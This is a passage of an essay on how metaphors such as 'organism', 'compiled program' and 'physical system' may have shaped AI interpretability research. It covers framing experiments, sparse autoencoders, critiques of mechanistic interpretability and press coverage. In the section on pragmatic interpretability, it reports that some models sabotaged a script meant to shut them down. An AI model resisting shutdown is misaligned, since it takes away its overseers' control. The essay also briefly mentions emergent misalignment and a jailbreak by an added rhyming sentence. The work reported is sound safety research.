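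A result that changes direction depending on how one answer is classified isn't very convincing. Their other new experiment is better, because its 521 participants chose only between street patrols and education. In the beast group, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent in the virus group. If the metaphor had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. The difference is also only about a third of the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had described their effect as larger than the gap between the parties.

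A German replication is about as inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and found the effect using a test that considers only differences in the expected direction. They left out the 26 per cent of people whose answers mixed reform and enforcement equally. When those answers were included, the difference was no longer significant.

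Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies, with 34,783 participants in total, that compared a metaphor with a neutral message. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. For metaphorical words alone it was 0.04, meaning the average reader of the metaphor was more persuaded than about 51.6 per cent of the neutral group (no effect would give 50 per cent). For metaphorical ideas it was 0.22, or about 58.7 per cent. One such idea is that an election is a race, which a journalist can convey by focusing on who is ahead, without using the word "race". Such a report also contains different information, so the larger figure partly reflects content. Still, the gap between words and ideas fits the history of the genetic code, where the label "code" seems to have mattered less than Gamow's idea of matching one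 alphabet to another.

So a metaphor can probably influence a choice a little without people noticing. The readers in these experiments spent a few minutes on a subject and never found out whether their policy worked. Researchers repeat a metaphor for years, which might strengthen its influence, but they also get results that can contradict it.

Much of the argument that metaphors steer science comes from close reading of texts. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) compares close reading of political texts with experiments on readers. The metaphors in the textual studies are typically more negative and more extreme than those in the experiments. Scholars who pick striking examples may therefore overestimate the effect of ordinary metaphors, and historians of science could make the same mistake.

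### Stated reasons and timing

Because so few readers noticed the metaphor's influence, researchers may have been influenced by biology even if they don't mention it as a reason. An explicit statement of that reason is more informative. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues pointed to what biologists had gained by looking at cells and argued that looking closely at neurons might be similarly useful.

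Some of the same people soon made a similar case with a different comparison. In 2021 a group at Anthropic that included Olah compared its work on small transformers to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Olah developed the comparison in a 2022 note, in which the weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory. Nobody can make sense of a program's memory without knowing where each variable is stored, so researchers need to split activations into parts they can understand separately. This reasoning supports looking for features, and it would have justified the turn to sparse autoencoders just as well as any comparison with cells.

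The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is older than either comparison. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a dictionary trained to describe photographs using only a few of its items at a time learns edge detectors like those in the visual part of the brain. In 2016 the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used a similar method to split the numerical representation of an ambiguous word, such as "tie", into its separate meanings. Their method did not require thinking of language as an organism. Neuroscience contributed a working technique to this research rather than a metaphor.

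These cases show that researchers could have arrived at their methods without the organism framing, much as Nirenberg decoded the first triplet without the coding theorists' methods. The framing may still have affected the people who used it.

The best evidence that the metaphors influenced research choices comes from the researchers who measured susceptibilities. They followed the growth of a body in the study that used an embryo metaphor, and looked for clusters in a later study that used a spectroscopy metaphor. They measured essentially the same quantity in both, so this is nearly a controlled comparison, except that they had also had time to learn from the first study before the second.

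### What other framings would have researchers measure

Suppose a chatbot agrees with its users too readily. Researchers who think of the network in different ways would probably start with different measurements.

| Framing | What to measure | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | Which features are active when the chatbot agrees, and what happens when researchers suppress them | A tested diagram of the parts involved |
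| Compiled program | Where the network stores the user's opinion, and which later steps use it | A procedure that a programmer could write down |
| Physical system | How agreement changes with model size, training time and length of conversation | A simple law that holds for many models |
| Practical problem | How well the cheapest method detects or reduces agreement in new conversations | A better score than simpler methods |

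The program framing and the organism framing lead to similar experiments, since both involve tracing parts and changing them. But reverse engineering ordinary software recovers something a programmer wrote, and a trained network has no original source code. Its computations may not divide into named variables.

The physical framing differs more. A physicist can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following any molecule, and some physicists hope to find equally simple descriptions of networks. Two studies found simple patterns in networks without having to determine what any single neuron does. In 2024 Jialin Mao and colleagues tracked the predictions of many image classifiers during training. The predictions followed paths close to a single surface with few dimensions, although the networks differed in design, size and starting weights. Larger networks followed similar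 paths, but faster. In 2025 Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues found that the activations of language models also stay near a surface with few dimensions, and that an equation with few parameters describes fairly well how they move from layer to layer.

Averages of this kind may be too coarse for safety work. If someone can get a harmful answer from a model by adding one rhyming sentence to a request, the failure depends on details that an average over millions of weights leaves out. Engineers also need quantities they can change easily and predictably, and a quantity that describes the whole network may be hard to change that way. The contrast with biology isn't sharp either, because neuroscientists use statistical physics to study brains, and physicists study abrupt changes as well as smooth laws.

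Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a pragmatic approach in December 2025, after moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible. They choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods before complicated ones. Earlier that year, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan had used simple methods, without needing to look inside the network, to investigate other researchers' reports that some models sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down. They read the models' written reasoning and suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the sabotage stopped.

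This approach tests every method on the same task, so an attractive metaphor is less likely to hide a poor method's weaknesses. However, the task may not represent the real problem well. Researchers who only pursue scores may also miss things nobody thought to test for, such as Haiku's early choice of a rhyme.

### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the field took the wrong approach from the start, and they blame the machine metaphor rather than the organism metaphor. The word "mechanistic" suggests clockwork, something people can take apart and understand step by step. Hendrycks and Hiscott think of a large network as a complex system, in which a huge number of parts affect one another weakly and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists don't predict the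 weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

Their most specific argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind probably can't capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short an explanation were enough, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that behaved the same way. A shorter description also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

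Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but researchers found in one study that the maps hardly changed when they set some of the classifier's layers to random values. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. When DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns on more than a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent".

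The argument from length works against anyone who promises a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is much weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. The codon table has 64 entries and doesn't come close to describing a cell, but it correctly explains one thing cells do. Their list also omits the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had published in March, seven weeks earlier. In one of them, the explanation tested by replacing Texas with California covered only one step of one answer, but it correctly predicted what the model would say.

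Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers compare a network's activations in, say, honest and dishonest answers, and use the difference to detect or change honesty. They call this a top-down approach. Defenders of mechanistic research can reply that they don't work neuron by neuron either, since a feature is usually a direction across many neurons. The bigger difference is that, once they have found a direction, mechanistic researchers trace how it arises, while representation engineers test whether it controls behaviour.

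Some critics go further and argue that there may be no shortcut to understanding a complicated agent, so the only reliable way to learn what it will do in a situation is to put it there. If so, even a perfect diagram of the network wouldn't let researchers predict its behaviour any faster than running it would. But researchers can still use their knowledge of a mechanism to choose which situations to try. For example, the "known answer" features gave them a reason to ask Haiku obscure questions about famous people.

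Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare networks to brains. They note that a model often keeps working after researchers remove whole layers, "not unlike" a brain, and take this as a reason not to study individual parts. Olah and colleagues use a comparison with neuroscience to support tracing individual neurons. The two groups draw on the same comparison to recommend opposite methods, so something other than the comparison must explain their choices.

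### Tools, budgets and a shared word

The availability of tools is another likely cause of research choices. Google's public sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 took about 15 per cent as much computing to train as the 9-billion-weight version of the model. Few universities could have paid for that. Once the autoencoders were free to download, a student could study their features in an afternoon, and many did. The autoencoders' popularity at that point is therefore weak evidence of how anyone pictured a network.

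Automation may also help explain the return to neurons in 2026. For *Zoom In*, people had to examine neurons by hand, which was practical for a few hundred neurons in a small network. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write the descriptions. This makes it practical to study every neuron in a large model, regardless of what, if anything, the researcher compares neurons to. Cammarata's arguments about superposition mattered too, but they would have been hard to test on a large language model in 2020.

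Companies' priorities also affect what people work on. In the essay that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise, Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI and sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. A company that wants a general diagnostic tool will fund different work from one that wants better scores on a few safety tasks. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that the field gets much of its attention because of Anthropic's leaders, sympathetic grant-makers and mathematically minded researchers who like neat explanations. They offer no measurements to support this, and taste presumably also influences people who prefer top-down methods.

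A word can also unite a community. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe trace how "mechanistic interpretability" acquired four meanings. The narrowest technical meaning covers only research that makes causal claims about a network's internals, while a broader one covers any study of those internals. People also use the phrase for a particular community that formed around Olah's work and concern about AI safety, and sometimes for interpretability as a whole. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models for years under other names, and many later adopted the new one.

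On this account, two people could do nearly the same experiment and describe it differently because they had different colleagues. They might also choose different experiments because they read different papers. The label would then affect research by influencing who talks to whom, regardless of the image it evokes. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, the label that had this effect was "mechanistic", which comes from machines. The organism framing spread within the same community, so its influence is very hard to separate from the community's.

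The different senses also make it easy to exaggerate. Hendrycks and Hiscott write on the AI Frontiers website that DeepMind researchers were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, but in the newsletter version they write that DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability. A newsletter reader could think that DeepMind had given up on a whole field rather than a technique.

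### How the organism reached the public

Olah and Lindsey had both warned readers not to take the biological comparisons too literally. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's feature "The new biologists" in its *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* issue. The contents page describes scientists who study language models "as if they were aliens instead of computer programs". Beside it is a line about a model that learned to write insecure code and then recommended hiring a hit man, a behaviour researchers call emergent misalignment.

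Comparing a model to an alien is different from comparing it to a cell or a worm, because people tend to imagine aliens with minds and plans. TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* repeated the story with both comparisons, referring to alien beings and "living systems". It attributes the new approach to the size of the models, which have become so complex that their makers "no longer fully understand how they work". But their makers never fully understood them, and the size of today's models can't have prompted the comparison, because Olah and colleagues were already comparing their work to cell biology in 2020, when they were studying InceptionV1, a network with fewer than ten million weights.

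Other popular accounts combine the framings. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes language models as "grown, not built" and, a few sentences later, suggests that it should be possible to "reverse engineer" them. It also notes that anyone with the computer can see all the neurons and connections, which the comparison with living things tends to obscure. None of this coverage can explain choices that researchers had made years before, but it could affect who enters the field next and what they expect to find.

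### How far the lessons of molecular biology apply

Biologists often kept a mistaken picture because they had no way to test it. Interpretability researchers with a network's weights can read every connection, make exact copies and run an intervention in seconds. In 2021, for example, researchers ran a test on a neuron in BERT that would be difficult to run on a nerve cell. They searched a large collection of text for the sentences that most activated the neuron and saw a clear pattern, but when they searched a different collection, the neuron responded most strongly to quite different sentences.

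If a framing affects which tests occur to people, it can delay a correction even when the test is quick. The interpretation of neuron 4e:55 as a detector of cats and cars lasted from 2020 to 2026, almost as long as the seven years between Gamow's diamond code and the first decoded triplet. Gamow's contemporaries had to wait for new chemistry, whereas anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 could have shown the model a picture of a fireboat, but nobody had a reason to.

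Outsiders also can't read the weights of the leading commercial models, so only a company's own staff can check many claims about them. A company may replace a model within months, whereas the codon table that biochemists completed in 1966 still applies to nearly every organism. Researchers may move on to the next model before anyone finds a mistake in an account of the old one.

Engineers can also change a network to fit the way they want to describe it, whereas Crick could not redesign the cell to make its genetic code comma-free. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, and found much smaller and clearer circuits in them than in ordinary models. A researcher who expects networks to have neat parts can train one that does. That may be very useful, but it isn't evidence that ordinary networks are built that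 way.

Keller's lesson about words with both an exact and a hopeful meaning transfers best, because better access to a network doesn't settle what a word means. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that philosophers should work with the field continuously to clarify its concepts, not just comment on it afterwards. The word "feature" shows why that might help. If a probe can read a direction that has no effect on the model's behaviour, no measurement can settle whether that direction should be called a feature.
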